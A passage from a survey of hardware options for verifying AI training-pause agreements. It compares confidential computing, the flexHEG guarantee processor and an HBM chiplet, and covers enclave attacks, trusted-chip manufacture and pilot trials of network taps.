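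The other option is to send random data over the fast network between racks, from servers that the verifier controls, and check that it comes back intact. At a rough estimate of 4 terabytes a second per rack, filling a GB200 rack's HBM and host memory would take about 8 seconds, and so would reading it back. Because the data would come from outside the rack, the counting argument would apply and no hashing would be necessary. But Plan A removes that network to prevent training, so the verifier would have to ensure that the racks could use it only to reach the checking servers.

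### Hardware that keeps watching

A component inside the server could keep monitoring after the inspector leaves, but the verifier would have to trust whoever made it. The table compares Nvidia's confidential computing, which isolates work on the GPU and signs a report on its software, with two proposals. One is a guarantee processor, a separate chip that monitors whether an accelerator follows agreed rules. The other is a chiplet (a small chip inside the accelerator's package) that sits under the HBM and monitors its traffic.

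| Hardware | Does it exist? | What the verifier must trust | Would it show that memory is empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's confidential computing | Yes | Nvidia, its signing keys and the chip's resistance to tampering | No |
| Guarantee processor | No, only as a design | The processor's design and manufacture, and the sealed enclosure around it | Not alone, but it could record what enters after a wipe |
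| Chiplet under the HBM | No, only as a proposal | The chiplet's design and manufacture | Possibly for HBM, but not for host memory or disks |

Nvidia's signed report covers firmware and driver versions, but an approved driver can load any model. A verifier could learn more by requiring the server to start approved software inside the protected environment and having that software clear the memory. The evidence that the memory was empty would then depend on the signature being trustworthy.

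Confidential computing can make an inspection harder. Cloud customers use it to keep the server's owner away from their data, and in an inspection the same isolation would keep the inspector away from the operator's data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that Nvidia lets other companies' devices read HBM directly, but that its current form of confidential computing blocks them. An inspector who wanted to read the HBM with such a device would need Nvidia to change this.

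Physical attacks are a further problem. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reported a cheap and simple attack that defeated the latest protected environments from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and an AI company has both on its own servers. All three chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. The attack also undermines SAGE, which depends on an Intel enclave.

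Petrie and Aarne's *flexHEG* design is meant for this situation. It pairs an open-source guarantee processor with a sealed enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it by permanently disabling the accelerator. In their preferred version, the guarantee processor sits in the path of data entering and leaving the accelerator, for example in a modified network card. It could then check that data without relying on the accelerator's internal operation.

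This would help with the time gap more than with the wipe. A processor that started monitoring before a wipe could record everything that entered afterwards, so the verifier would not have to repeat the wipe until something suspicious appeared in the record. But the record would have to cover every route into the machine, and a processor in the network card would miss data from a disk already inside the tray.

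Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the processor into new accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain important for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is roughly 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitting would be quicker, but an operator could more easily separate an added component from the accelerator it monitors. Petrie and Aarne aim for large-scale deployment by 2027, but flexHEG is still only a design.

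The chiplet that Petrie proposes in *Guaranteeable Memory* comes closest to answering the inspector's question directly. This open-source chiplet could authenticate snapshots of the HBM, the instructions the GPU receives and random samples of its work. A snapshot of the whole HBM would show whether it held anything unapproved, without a fill or a time limit. The chiplet's position under the memory would make it hard to tamper with, and the verifier would not have to trust the main chip. But the proposal was a workshop paper in 2025, and the chiplet could not be added to accelerators already in service.

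Both proposals also need a chip that rival governments trust. Cankaya advises researchers not to prioritise building one. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An open design isn't enough, because the manufactured chip may differ from it. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly invisible even under an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, both sides have to trust only simple optical parts, such as the fibre splitters that copy the traffic, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

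Engineers have begun testing the measures outside the chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot of network taps and re-run work on a rack of H200s. It also describes a trial by the startup Lucid Computing on H100 servers, in which a government-funded team attacks the measures and publishes the results, including the failures.

In the December 2026 survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes that verification tools are not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would later make it possible to turn the data centres back on.
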